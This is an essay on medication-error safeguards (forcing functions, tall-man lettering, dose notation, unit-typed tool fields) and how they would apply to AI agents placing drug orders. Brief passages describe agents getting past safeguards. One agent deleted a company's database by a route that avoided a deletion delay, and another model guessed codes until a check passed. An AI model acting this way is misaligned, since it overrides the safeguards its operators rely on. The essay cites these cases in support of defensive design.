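Potassium chloride is a common treatment for low potassium, but injecting it undiluted into a vein can kill within minutes. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *High Risk Medication Alert* (2021), which republishes a warning from 2003, describes a patient whose hand hurt where a drip went in. Someone flushed the line with what looked like an ampoule of salt water from the cupboard, but it was potassium chloride, and the patient died.

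Staff had also picked up potassium instead of frusemide, a drug that patients often take alongside it, and had prepared potassium infusions incorrectly. The alert attributes all of these errors to the ampoules being kept on the wards, and recommends replacing them with ready-diluted solutions. It quotes the physician Lucian Leape, who calls this a forcing function, "a procedure that makes a certain type of error impossible".

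Donald Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things*, describes forcing functions as constraints under which failure at one stage prevents the next step. He distinguishes three kinds, which could each have a counterpart in an agent's tools:

| Kind | What it does | Norman's example | Possible version for an ordering agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Makes steps happen in the right order | A microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens | The system refuses a weight-based order until the agent has read a current weight |
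| Lock-in | Keeps someone from stopping too early | A program asks about unsaved work before it closes | The session stays open while the agent's notes mention an order it has not placed |
| Lockout | Keeps people away from a danger | A gate on the stairs stops people fleeing a fire from running on into the basement | The list of products the agent can order leaves out concentrated potassium |

The lock-in would address the failed action that Liu and colleagues saw most often in PhysicianBench.

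Factory engineers had the same idea, which Shigeo Shingo, an engineer at Toyota, called poka-yoke, Japanese for mistake-proofing. Grout and Downs's *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC* retells his example of a worker who sometimes forgot to put a spring under one of two buttons. The fix was to put two springs in a dish before starting, so that a leftover spring revealed the omission. A welding machine at General Motors went further by preventing an error. It checked for a nut by passing a current through it, and did not weld if the nut was missing.

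According to *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a chapter in a patient safety handbook, mistake-proofing works better on slips than on mistakes because the designer has to know the correct intention in advance. This could seriously limit how well it works for agents, since most of their errors in Wang's poker experiment were mistakes.

But some actions are wrong whatever anyone intends. No patient needs liquid food in a vein, yet feeding tubes, drips and epidural lines long shared a connector called a luer, which let staff join any of them to any other. ECRI's *Survey results reveal tubing misconnections are common and underreported*, from the newsletter of the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), cites one review with 116 misconnected feeding tubes and 21 deaths. Another included 133 misconnections involving lines near the spine, with 26 deaths.

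Newer feeding syringes have a connector called ENFit, which does not attach to a luer connector. NRFit, the version for epidural and spinal lines, is 20% narrower than a luer. A nurse who has never heard of either cannot make the wrong connection, provided that the hospital has bought the new parts. In a survey of 261 clinicians in 2023 and 2024, 48% said their organization had converted to ENFit and 9% to NRFit.

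A tool field that takes a bare number is a kind of luer connector, since it accepts milligrams, micrograms and pounds alike.

### The hierarchy of effectiveness

ISMP ranks safeguards by how little they depend on people's diligence. ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness* gives the 2026 version:

| Leverage | Strategies | Examples |
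|---|---|---|
| High | Forcing functions, barriers and fail-safes, automation | A health record that does not let anyone change the intravenous route for the cancer drug vincristine; barcode scanning |
| Medium | Standardization, redundancy, warnings and checklists | Weights in metric units only; an independent double check; a dose warning that staff can override |
| Low | Rules, education, available information, appeals to be careful | Training for new staff; a reminder to read the label |

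ISMP recommends combining several levels, and warns that hospitals often rely on the lowest one alone because it is quick and easy.

The ranking rests more on expert judgment about how people fail than on trials. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) acknowledges that most proposed measures against medication errors are based on expert opinion. Experts also disagree about the order. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* lists standardized equipment among the strongest measures and double checks among the weakest, while ISMP puts standardization and double checks on the same level.

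Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, question the whole approach. They applied a similar hierarchy, from US occupational safety, to 42 safeguards that clinical teams had planned at four British hospitals. Of these, 35 ranked as weak, including measures as different as a trolley of equipment for treating sepsis and a poster praising good performance. They argue that such labels don't reflect how well a measure is designed or whether it fits the hazard. "Training", for instance, can mean a lecture or a realistic simulation, and if staff don't know a procedure, teaching them may do more than new equipment.

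*Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors* (Koeck, Young and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on the other side. It reviewed 20 studies from children's care and found that those using higher-level measures were more likely to report fewer errors. However, 17 of the studies compared errors before and after a change without a control group, and all 17 had a serious or critical risk of bias.

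The individual results also do not follow the ranking neatly. On one German children's ward, the share of drug-handling steps with an error fell from 64% to 23% after staff received a handout, an hour of teaching and a reference book. An electronic workflow system in an American hospital pharmacy cut dispensing errors only from 9.8 to 8.2 per 10,000 doses, though the pharmacy had far fewer errors to begin with.

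Using the hierarchy changes what hospitals plan. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan, Weatherby and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a Toronto hospital group built the hierarchy into its reviews of serious incidents, the share of recommendations aimed at the system rather than at people rose from 16% to 30%. Harm to patients also fell, but the group was making other changes at the same time, so Lan and colleagues could not attribute the fall to the hierarchy.

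Even for potassium, the best-known example, the evidence does not show that deaths fell. Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert*, inspected 207 clinical areas in England and Wales shortly after a national alert restricted potassium concentrate. They found it in only five areas that lacked permission to keep it, although just 30% of the junior doctors they interviewed had heard of the alert. Removing the ampoules from an area prevents their use there even by doctors who don't know the rule. But one pharmacist reported that a consultant had since injected one of the stronger ready-made solutions straight into a vein, so some of the risk may have moved to the solutions that replaced the concentrate.

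The case for removing the ampoules therefore rests mainly on how removal works, which is easy to follow and hard to dispute for that one error. This mechanism is also what needs examining when an agent replaces the person at the cupboard.

### Four premises for carrying a safeguard over

A hospital that relies on an existing safeguard to control a new agent is making an argument with four premises:

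1. The agent makes the same error as people do.
2. The safeguard works through something that does not depend on human sight, memory or fatigue.
3. The agent cannot act by a route that avoids the safeguard.
4. The safeguard does not block so many correct actions that operators turn it off.

If all four are true, the safeguard should stop the agent's error about as well as it stops a person's.

#### The same error

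Agents don't press a key twice or overlook a faint decimal point, and they sometimes invent an identifier, which few nurses would do. A safeguard that acts on the cause of a human error may therefore guard against errors that agents don't make. For example, a rule against writing 5.0 mg is useful only if the reader might miss the decimal point.

Differences in how agents and people make errors matter much less for safeguards that act on the result, because these only require the agent to produce the same wrong action. Taking potassium off the wards removed the opportunity for several errors with different causes. A dose limit that blocks 1,000 mcg of levothyroxine will do so whether a doctor typed an extra zero or an agent misread the patient's weight.

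#### Sight, memory and fatigue

This premise may seem too strict. ISMP ranks rules and education low because people forget or break them. A model does not get tired, and a hospital can put its dosing policy in the agent's instructions for every task, whereas a nurse may have heard it once in training. Perhaps agents would follow written rules so reliably that rules and education belong near the top of the ranking.

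A safeguard that relies on the reader's attention, such as a warning, a checklist or tall-man lettering, has to be tested again on each new reader. How well it worked with nurses isn't much of a guide to how well it will work with an agent. Such safeguards may work for some models and some rules, but when del Campo and colleagues added a warning about consistent units to their agent's instructions, the agent still failed to produce a single valid route. A program that rejects any dose above 200 mcg doesn't need to be retested in this way, because it treats the number the same whoever sent it.

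#### Other routes

Trains and some power tools have a dead man's switch, which stops the machine if the operator lets go. Norman notes that some operators tied the switch down or put a weight on it. An agent can get around a safeguard without meaning to. One deleted PocketOS's database without triggering Railway's deletion delay, which then applied only to deletions made on Railway's website.

An agent that can run code and read files may have more routes than anyone can list. Nobody has to list them to establish this premise if they all pass through one point and the check is there.

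*Failure of a “foolproof” pin-index medical pipeline system* (Ishimura, Ikuta and Yamamoto, 2016) describes gas outlets in a Japanese operating room that were supposed to accept only the right hose. The metal socket underneath fitted several kinds of hose, and only a plastic cover made it specific to one gas. One morning, an anesthesiologist found that the cover of an oxygen outlet was missing, and nobody knew when it had come off. The manufacturer then fixed the cover more firmly and changed the metal part so that it would accept only the right hose even without a cover.

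An agent may avoid a check in one tool by using another. A check built into the pharmacy system, the bank's system or the pump applies whichever tool the agent uses, as long as the agent's access rights don't allow it to change the check. Software checks can also disappear unnoticed, for example after an update. A hospital could test for this by sending a deliberately wrong order for a fictional patient every morning and confirming that the system refuses it.

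#### Blocked correct actions

Norman warns that many people will disable forcing functions when they become a nuisance. False stops still matter when an agent, rather than a doctor, places the orders. The agent feels no annoyance and can resubmit an order in seconds, but people decide whether the check stays on and have to deal with the orders it holds up. If the system leaves the agent to deal with them, the agent may simply try other values until one passes, as GPT-OSS-120B did when it guessed a priority code.

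The number of false stops for each real error the check catches is

(1 − p) × f / (p × s)

where p is the share of orders that are wrong, s is the share of wrong orders that the check blocks, and f is the share of correct orders that it blocks. Suppose the check blocks 90% of wrong orders and 2% of correct ones. If one order in 1,000 is wrong, there are about 22 false stops for each real error. If a better agent gets only one in 10,000 wrong, there are about 222. The staff's workload hardly changes, but they now see a real error so rarely that the check looks useless. A hospital could therefore be most tempted to turn a check off just after upgrading its agent, even though each remaining error is as dangerous as before.

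The potassium restrictions faced the same pressure. Many clinicians had opposed removing the concentrate, because a patient with dangerously low potassium needs treatment quickly. The British alert let intensive care units keep it, and other wards were to use ready-diluted solutions. When one hospital had to wait three months for some of these solutions, its assistant chief pharmacist told Lankshear and colleagues that without a constant supply, people would return to the old practice. Likewise, an agent that is not allowed to order the concentrate needs a diluted product it can order instead.

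### What leads people and agents into error

Hospitals also try to remove the conditions that make errors likely. One American hospital in the review by Koeck and colleagues put a mat in front of the drug cabinet to mark a zone where nobody should distract the nurse. An agent has no use for the mat, but some of the conditions behind human errors have rough counterparts in software:

| Condition in people | Nearest counterpart in an agent | What might help the agent |
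|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Lost state, after a restart or when software condenses a long conversation | A saved record of what it has done and what remains |
| Fatigue | A long context, with old values and earlier errors still in it | A fresh session for each patient |
| Crowded shelves with similar ampoules | Ambiguous fields and long lists of similar records | Field names that include the unit; search results with dates of birth |

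An interrupted nurse is only loosely comparable to a restarted agent. A nurse who comes back from a phone call usually remembers being interrupted, but the Lobstar Wilde agent had no sign after its restart that anything was missing.

The remedies can also conflict. Rest makes a tired nurse more alert without erasing what the nurse knows about the patients. Starting a new session removes old errors from an agent's context, but it also removes useful facts unless someone has arranged to save them. If the agent saved a wrong patient weight, that error will carry over into the new session.

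The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care attributes confusion between frusemide and potassium to habit, because staff so often handled the two drugs together. An agent might also substitute one for the other if the two often appear together in its training text, even though their names look nothing alike.

The greatest difference is in how errors are spread over time. Suppose 1,000 nurses each have an independent 1% chance of making a certain error on any day. Their hospitals will see about ten errors a day in total, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model all misread the same ambiguous field, which appears on one day in 100. The average is still ten errors a day, but all 1,000 happen on the same day. Pharmacists who could easily sort out ten wrong orders could not review 1,000 before some of the drugs reached patients.

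Repairs can spread just as fast, because a developer who corrects the ambiguous field corrects it for every copy of the agent that uses the tool. The potassium alert, by contrast, had to reach hospitals ward by ward, and most junior doctors never heard of it. A faulty correction would also reach every copy, so it would be safer to try each change on a few wards first.

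## Changing how names and numbers are written

A hospital can remove concentrated potassium from its wards, but it needs both hydroxyzine and hydralazine in its catalogue. Hospitals often change how such similar names look. They also have rules for writing doses so that a reader who misses a decimal point does not read a tenfold dose. Both measures are meant to prevent visual misreading, so it is doubtful that they would help an agent that receives typed text.

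### Tall-man lettering

Tall-man lettering capitalizes the part of a drug name that distinguishes it from a similar one. For example, the cancer drugs vinblastine and vincristine become vinBLAStine and vinCRIStine. *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?* (Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter, 2015) sets out the reasoning. If people mix up some names because they misread them, making the names look less alike should prevent some of the errors. Tall-man lettering should not help someone who mishears a name over the phone or remembers the wrong one.

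The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a list of drug names with some letters capitalized to tell them apart in 2001, and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) has kept a longer one since 2008. ISMP (2023) chooses the capitals using a rule called CD3 where it can. The rule capitalizes each name from the first letter that differs, then returns the ending they share to lowercase. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine both start with "hydr" and end with "zine", so they become hydrOXYzine and hydrALAzine. The FDA's list has hydrALAZINE, which doesn't follow the rule.

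The same capital letters also have to distinguish a drug name from every name it could be confused with. The lists pair hydroxyzine with hydralazine, hydrochlorothiazide and hydromorphone. Karet (2023), in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, found that 72% of the listed generic names are more similar to the name of some other marketed drug than to their listed partner.

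### Laboratory experiments

Most experiments show people drug names briefly on a screen and count how often they confuse two similar ones. The table gives error rates in percent for five groups of participants, taken from the reviews *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) and *A systematic literature review of LASA error interventions* (Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, 2020). LASA stands for look-alike, sound-alike.

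| Task | Participants | Lowercase | Tall-man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two names has just appeared | 133 health professionals | 22 | 16 to 18 |
| Say whether two names are the same | 40 engineering students | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Say whether two names are the same | 40 pharmacy students | 9.8 | 4.5 |
| Notice that a name is missing from a list that contains its look-alike | 127 health professionals | 4.3 | 3.1 |
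| Memorize a name and find it on a mock pharmacy shelf | 40 nurses | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The nurses' result could be due to chance. In the other four groups tall-man lettering helped, though by very different amounts.

The first row comes from *The influence of 'Tall Man' lettering on errors of visual perception* (Darker, Gerrett and colleagues, 2011). The study's software adjusted the screen for each participant until the names were barely legible, so that everyone made errors. The error rate with tall-man names was 16% or 18%, depending on which letters were capitalized. But it was also 16% when the whole name was in capitals, which doesn't highlight the letters that differ. Darker and colleagues concluded that the benefit may come from the size of the letters. If so, a hospital could get the same benefit from larger print.

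The pharmacy students made even fewer errors when the distinguishing letters were bold (3.3%) or red (2.8%) instead of capitalized, and the fewest when they were both bold and capitalized (2.5%). Emphasizing the right letters seems to help, but capitals are not an especially good way to do it.

*Effects of Text Enhancement on Reduction of Look-Alike Drug Name Confusion* (Wang, Tao and Yan, 2021) pooled 20 trials from 11 articles and reached a similar conclusion. It distinguished omission errors from commission errors. An omission error is mistaking two different names for the same one, which can lead to a patient getting the wrong drug. A commission error is seeing a difference between two identical names, which usually only wastes time.

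Tall-man lettering reduced omission errors by 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.02), and bold type reduced them by 1.03 standard deviations. Neither affected commission errors or response times. Both reductions are measured relative to the spread of the results, so they don't give the share of errors prevented.

It is less clear who benefits most from tall-man lettering. In *Tallman lettering as a strategy for differentiation in look-alike, sound-alike drug names*, DeHenau, Becker and colleagues (2016) showed people a screen of drug labels that flickered between two versions, one of which had a drug name replaced by a similar one. People spotted 95% of the changes with tall-man names and 86% without. Health professionals gained more than laypeople, but in the table the engineering students gained more than the pharmacy students.

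DeHenau and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when participants already knew both names. This is a problem for hospitals, because the staff who handle both drugs every day have the most opportunities to swap them.

Capitals may even reduce accuracy when the task depends on memory. In one of the experiments Bryan and colleagues reviewed, bold tall-man letters raised practising nurses' accuracy from 92.7% to 96.2% when they compared briefly displayed names. In another experiment, which tested recognition memory, the nurses' accuracy fell from 96.6% to 87.2%.

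### Syringes, hospitals and the quasi-placebo effect

A more realistic test in 2020 involved 30 intensive care nurses at the University Hospital Zurich. A drug name appeared in the hospital's computer system, and the nurse had to pick the matching syringe from a set of ten, some with similar names. Each nurse did this five times with tall-man labels and five times with ordinary ones. The nurses picked the wrong syringe in 8 of 150 attempts with ordinary labels and in 1 of 150 with tall-man labels.

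The difference is barely statistically significant. With one more error with tall-man lettering, a simple comparison of the two counts would not have been significant. Twenty-two of the nurses made no errors, so they contributed nothing to the comparison. The nurses also worked in daytime, without the fatigue and interruptions of an ordinary shift.

Eye-tracking glasses showed that the nurses looked at tall-man labels for longer and went back to them more often. *Drug name confusion*, an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Filik, Purdy and colleagues (2004), also found fewer errors with tall-man names, but its participants looked at the wrong packs for less time, 1.4 seconds instead of 1.9. The capitals may let people dismiss a wrong name faster, or they may slow people down and make them compare names. The two studies used different tasks, and both effects may occur.

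In *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors*, Zhong, Feinstein and colleagues (2015) searched nine years of drug records from 42 American children's hospitals, covering about 1.7 million stays, for signs of 12 drug mix-ups. A typical sign was one day of hydroxyzine followed by three days of hydralazine, which suggests that someone ordered the wrong drug and then corrected it. If tall-man lettering worked, these patterns should have become rarer after 2007, when the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommended it.

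The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the study's leader works, reports no break in the error trend around 2007. The errors were already rare. Larmené-Beld and colleagues report 0.64 to 1.44 potential errors per 1,000 stays without tall-man lettering and 0.50 to 0.75 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is the largest test of tall-man lettering, but Lambert and colleagues point out serious gaps in it. Zhong and colleagues did not know which hospitals had adopted the lettering, when, or for which names, so they may partly have measured the effect of a recommendation that hospitals ignored. Their method could only detect errors that someone corrected within four days. Nobody checked the charts, so they also could not distinguish errors from cases where a patient needed both drugs.

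Bryan and colleagues excluded the study because it was a before-and-after observational study, not a randomized controlled trial. Their review covers six laboratory studies with between 11 and 127 participants each, four of which favoured tall-man lettering. Bryan and colleagues rated the evidence as low in quality and the lettering as marginally effective. They suggested that it has a "quasi-placebo effect", meaning that people benefit more if they know what the capitals are for. A reader who knows that the capitals in hydrOXYzine are a warning will check the name again, whichever letters are capitalized.

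An early British experiment supports this idea, since tall-man names reduced errors only after participants had learned their purpose. Lambert and colleagues are more suspicious of such results, because people who know what an experimenter hopes to find may try harder for ten minutes but are unlikely to keep the purpose of the capitals in mind through a long shift.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Evaluating the Effect of the Australian List of Tall Man Names* (2011) describes an experiment in which 35 pharmacists and 29 junior doctors saw a name for 0.4 seconds, counted backwards in threes so that they could not rehearse it, and then chose between that name and a similar one. The names were in ordinary type, in tall-man letters or, as a control, with capitals in random places. The pharmacists chose wrongly 7.1%, 6.6% and 6.0% of the time, respectively, and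 the doctors 17.9%, 16.5% and 18.4%. Neither group's error rates differed significantly between the three styles. Random capitals slowed the pharmacists down, but tall-man letters did not.

ISMP still recommends tall-man lettering as one measure among several, and argues that waiting for "irrefutable, scientific proof" undervalues the existing evidence. Lambert and colleagues reply that even a harmless measure takes up the time of technical staff who could be installing something better. Both want a proper comparison, and in 2023 ISMP was taking part in a four-year project at Northwestern University, led by Lambert and funded by the FDA, to compare tall-man lettering with other ways of emphasizing names. So far, the evidence supports a small effect on reading in the laboratory, but no one has detected an effect in patients.

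### Rules for writing doses

Three rules for numbers deal with tenfold misreadings:

- No zero after a decimal point, because 1.0 mg can pass for 10 mg.
- Always a zero before a decimal point. Someone who misses the point in .5 mg reads 5 mg.
- The word "units" in full, so that nobody reads the U in 10U as a zero.

All three are on the Joint Commission's "Do Not Use" list, which dates from 2004, and on ISMP's longer list of error-prone abbreviations and dose designations. ISMP compiled its list from error reports, which can prove that a notation has misled someone but not how many errors a ban prevents. The rules also don't prevent miscalculated doses or wrongly programmed pumps, the main sources of tenfold errors at the children's hospital in Toronto.

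Even so, these rules are easier to justify than tall-man lettering, because two of them remove the mark that people misread. For example, 1 mg has no decimal point to overlook. A leading zero doesn't remove the decimal point, but a reader who misses the decimal point in 0.5 sees 05, which is odd enough that they may check it again.

### What a model reads instead

None of the experiments above tested a language model, and there is reason to doubt that the capitals would help one. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine look similar to a person, but a model that receives them as typed text gets two different token sequences, which are no harder to tell apart than any other two. Capitals only replace these with another two different sequences.

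OpenAI has published the tokenizer for GPT-4o, the program that divides text into text tokens for that model. It first cuts the text into pieces according to a fixed pattern, then divides each piece into tokens from its vocabulary. No token can cross from one piece to the next. The pattern starts a new piece wherever a capital follows a lowercase letter, with these results:

| Lowercase name | Pieces | Tall-man name | Pieces |
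|---|---|---|---|
| hydroxyzine | hydroxyzine | hydrOXYzine | hydr, OXYzine |
| hydralazine | hydralazine | hydrALAZINE | hydr, ALAZINE |
| vincristine | vincristine | vinCRIStine | vin, CRIStine |
| cisplatin | cisplatin | CISplatin | CISplatin |

A person sees hydrOXYzine as the familiar name with three letters emphasized, but the model gets "hydr" and then "OXYzine", a string that rarely occurs outside lists and hospital software. The model learns about the drug mostly from text that spells the name in lowercase, so it has to learn separately that the tall-man form means the same thing. Large models very probably have learned this, since tall-man names appear in a good deal of medical text. A small model might be less reliable, especially with rare drugs.

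However, the drug-name experiment by Mo and colleagues found no link between how a name splits and errors, which suggests that splitting is a poor basis for predicting them. Capitals could help a model slightly, harm it slightly or make no difference.

Capitals inside drug names could also cause trouble outside the model. If the hospital's catalogue lists hydrOXYzine and the software compares names letter by letter, it will reject an agent's order for hydroxyzine. The agent then has to try another spelling or another name, and trying another name could turn a harmless rejection into a wrong order. Ignoring case when comparing names avoids the problem, and the screen can still display the capitals for people.

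Typed text removes most of the original danger with numbers. The same tokenizer turns 10 into a single token and 1.0 into three (a 1, a point and a 0), and the point can't be too faint to read. The tokenizer also separates letters from digits, so it would split "propranolol10mg" into "propranolol", "10" and "mg", and the final l could not join the number as it did for the human reader. The model can still misuse or miscopy the number afterwards, but for other reasons.

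The rules become relevant again when the agent reads an image. If a doctor's order arrives as a fax or a photograph, a program has to turn it into text, and it can miss a faint decimal point just as a nurse can. The agent would then receive 10, with no sign that the original was 1.0. Tall-man lettering might help here too, because the program has to distinguish names by how they look, although it may not make the same errors as a person.

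Tool calls happen to enforce some of the notation rules because agents usually write them in JSON, a standard text format for data. JSON does not allow a number to begin with a decimal point, so software rejects .5 and accepts 0.5. The software also treats 1.0 and 1 as the same quantity, so a trailing zero is harmless in a number field. Neither protection applies if the dose field takes free text.

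Agents can also write doses in a form that people misread. Many programming languages print the number 1 as "1.0" when it is stored as a decimal, so an agent that calculates a dose in code and pastes the result into a note may well write "1.0 mg", which a nurse could misread as 10 mg. Agents may also pick up trailing zeros from laboratory results, where the Joint Commission allows them to show how precise a measurement is, and use them in doses. The simplest remedy is for the software that displays or prints the dose to format the number, so that the format does not depend on the agent.

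### Written warnings

If Bryan and colleagues are right, much of the benefit of tall-man lettering comes from warning the reader that a name is risky. A developer can give an agent that warning in words instead of unusual capitals, either in the agent's instructions or in the tool's description: "Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. Do not confuse it with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure." This is probably the closest equivalent to tall-man lettering for an agent. Unlike tall-man lettering, it also gives the agent a fact to compare with the patient's diagnosis.

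The evidence that such warnings work is thin. Three studies described earlier included one:

| Warning or instruction | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep units consistent across software libraries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No valid spacecraft route, though units were only one of several causes |
| Doctors often combine two tablet strengths to make up a dose | gpt-oss-120b | The model still took a second ramipril prescription for a duplicate |
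| Weigh the evidence before accepting a drug name | Several, mostly small | More invented drugs rejected, but also slightly more real ones |

The first two results show that a warning does not guarantee correct behaviour, but not whether it has any effect, because neither study reported how often the same model failed without it. Only the third study made that comparison, and the warning helped somewhat, with a small drawback. It also made the models more cautious in general, much as tall-man letters might make a reader suspicious of every name written with them. None of the three studies measured how often an agent ordered the wrong one of two similar drugs.

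It is also unclear how many warnings to give an agent. The FDA and ISMP lists contained 142 generic names when Karet analysed them. A developer could put a warning about every name in the agent's instructions, but nearly all of them would be irrelevant to any given order. Alternatively, the tool could return a warning only when the agent searches for a listed drug. This seems better because it keeps the instructions short and puts the warning next to the decision it concerns, but none of the results above are evidence for or against it.

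### An experiment that would settle it

The Australian experiment could be adapted to agents with few changes. Each task would ask the agent to order one drug from a confusable pair, and the catalogue search would return both. Three versions would show the names in lowercase, in tall-man letters or with random capitals. A fourth would add a written warning to the lowercase names, and a fifth would use tall-man letters and explain their purpose, to test for a quasi-placebo effect. The experiment would measure the share of orders for the wrong drug in the pair.

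Random capitals are worth including because they would show whether tall-man names help by highlighting the letters that differ or only by looking unusual. If both reduced errors equally, the agent would be responding to the unusual capitalization. Some tasks should also use different formats in the request and the catalogue, since a doctor will type hydroxyzine even where the catalogue has hydrOXYzine.

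The experiment is easier in one respect with a model, which can do the same task in all five formats, in a fresh session each time. Each Australian participant could see any given pair of names in only one format, because they would have remembered the pair.

Comparing formats requires a test that produces enough errors. A strong model given two names and a short request will almost always choose correctly, so every format will look equally good. Counting backwards made the task harder for the Australian participants. For an agent, harder tasks could involve several patients, a long record or a change of drug partway through.

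The number of tasks needed for each format is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates with the two formats, and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent orders the wrong drug in 1% of tasks and tall-man letters halve that, the formula gives about 4,700 tasks per format. With the 90 pairs of names from the Australian experiment, that means about 52 different tasks for each pair. If the error rate is one in 1,000, which Lambert and colleagues give as the approximate rate of wrong-drug errors among people, the number rises to about 47,000. Software could generate and score that many, whereas the Zurich researchers had to work with nine errors.

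## Typed quantities, closed lists and calculation outside the model

A developer can build a tool so that an agent has fewer chances to get units and similar codes wrong, instead of warning the agent about them. The tool can require a unit with every number, offer a list of valid codes instead of a blank field, and do the arithmetic itself.

### Four versions of a dose field

The levothyroxine order for the fictional Maria Keller, whose dose is 100 mcg, shows how much a better field can help. In the simplest version of the tool, the "dose" field takes a number without a unit. The agent enters 100, and the tool applies the unit its programmer chose. If that unit is milligrams, the order is a thousand times too high, but the call still looks normal.

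A second version calls the field dose_mg. The agent can see the unit, but it has to convert 100 mcg to 0.1 mg before filling it in. Mistral Small 4's frequent errors on Atta-Duncan's word problems seem to have come from skipping conversions like this.

A model can enter the wrong number even when the field's name states the unit. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open-weight model, had to create calendar entries with a field called duration_minutes. Asked for a 30-minute meeting, the model got the date, time and attendee right but entered 180 for the duration.

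The third version pairs the number with a unit code, so the agent can pass on 100 mcg just as the doctor wrote it. FHIR has a data type for this, called Quantity. Its unit codes usually come from the Unified Code for Units of Measure, or UCUM, which is designed for communication between machines rather than people. Keller's dose would look like this:

| Part | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| value | 100 | The number |
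| unit | mcg | What people see on the screen |
| system | UCUM | Where the code comes from |
| code | ug | What software calculates with |

UCUM settles some old ambiguities. For example, the d in "mg/kg/d" always means day, an ambiguity that led to the phenytoin overdose Kaushal discusses. UCUM also lets people add a comment to a code in braces, but HL7, the organization that publishes FHIR, advises against this because such codes can mislead. Software ignores the comment, so it would treat mg{per_kg} as plain mg, the reverse of the Septra confusion. Another risk is that the screen could show mg while the code is ug, unless the tool generates the displayed unit from the code.

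The fourth version adds a server that uses these codes to look up the unit, check that it measures the right kind of quantity (here, mass) and convert the amount to the pharmacy's own unit. UCUM supplies the multipliers, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial*. An agent could then write 100 ug, 0.1 mg or 0.0001 g and place the same order. The server would reject 100 mL, because that is a volume, and 1.6 ug/kg, because the field takes a total dose.

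Some conversions require more than a fixed multiplier. The server needs the product's concentration to convert milliliters to milligrams, and the substance's identity to convert millimoles to milligrams. If it cannot look up this information, it should reject the call.

Here is how the four versions deal with some errors an agent might make:

| Agent's error | dose | dose_mg | Number and unit code | Converting server |
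|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the unit | Goes through | Goes through | Stopped | Stopped |
| Gives a volume instead of a mass | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through if the schema allows mL | Stopped |
| Orders 100 mg instead of 100 mcg | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |
| Orders 1,000 mcg instead of 100 mcg | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |

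Even the best version accepts the last two orders, because both are valid masses. With the third and fourth versions, the agent has less reason to write those orders, since it can copy the doctor's number and unit together.

### What unit types prove

The server's own code can also mix up units. Some programming languages guard against this with types. A type is a kind of value, such as text or a whole number. The compiler, which prepares the code to run, rejects code that mixes types incorrectly.

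Andrew Kennedy extended this idea to units in a 1996 thesis, and Microsoft built it into its language F# in 2008. In Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#*, Kennedy calculates how fast someone who jumped out of a window would hit the ground. The compiler derives the answer's unit, meters per second, from the units of height and gravity. When he tries to add a height to an acceleration, it reports an error.

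In Keller's case, a program would multiply 1.6 mcg/kg by 62.5 kg. The kilograms cancel, leaving 100 mcg. If the program labelled her weight as 138 pounds, the result would be in mcg × lb/kg, and the compiler would reject it as a dose in mcg. The compiler could not catch the error if the record contained 138 without a unit and the programmer had labelled that field as kilograms.

As Allen (2026) explains in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, Kennedy also proved that programs that pass such a check and contain no conversions cannot depend on how large a unit is. For example, if a function calculates a triangle's area from its base and height, switching from meters to centimeters makes both inputs 100 times larger, and Kennedy's theorem guarantees that the output becomes exactly 10,000 times larger.

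The check therefore catches meters added to feet but not 50 mg in place of 5 mg, because both doses are masses. Even a function that multiplies every dose by ten would pass the check and satisfy the theorem, because its result is still in milligrams.

Conversions are a weak point in F#'s unit checking because the programmer writes each factor by hand. Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)* gives the example of converting grams to kilograms by dividing by 1000 g/kg. If the programmer typed 100 g/kg, the units would still match and the compiler would accept it. Allen cites a similar error in a weather model, which converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, making the result a trillion times too small.

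Allen's own language has conversions built in and checks whether the declared factors agree with each other. Suppose a programmer declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 meters and a yard is 0.9 meters. Going from yards to meters by way of feet gives 0.9144, so the checker finds

3 × 0.3048 / 0.9 = 1.016

and rejects the declarations because the result is not 1. A single wrong factor with nothing to contradict it would pass. But Allen also has a procedure that can prove, for some programs, that no error in the factors could change the answer. A program that converts meters to feet and back is one example.

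F# checks units only when it compiles a program and then discards them (F# language specification, *Units of Measure*), so any number the program sends elsewhere travels without its unit. Kennedy thinks unit checks would very probably have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter. They could have caught the error if the ground software had declared its output as newton-seconds and the compiler had found pound-seconds. Checking only the navigators' program would not have helped, because that program would have labelled the incoming figures as newton-seconds and the compiler would have found no inconsistency.

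A tool call crosses the same kind of boundary because it reaches the tool as text. It has to carry a unit code, which the receiving program has to turn back into a type.

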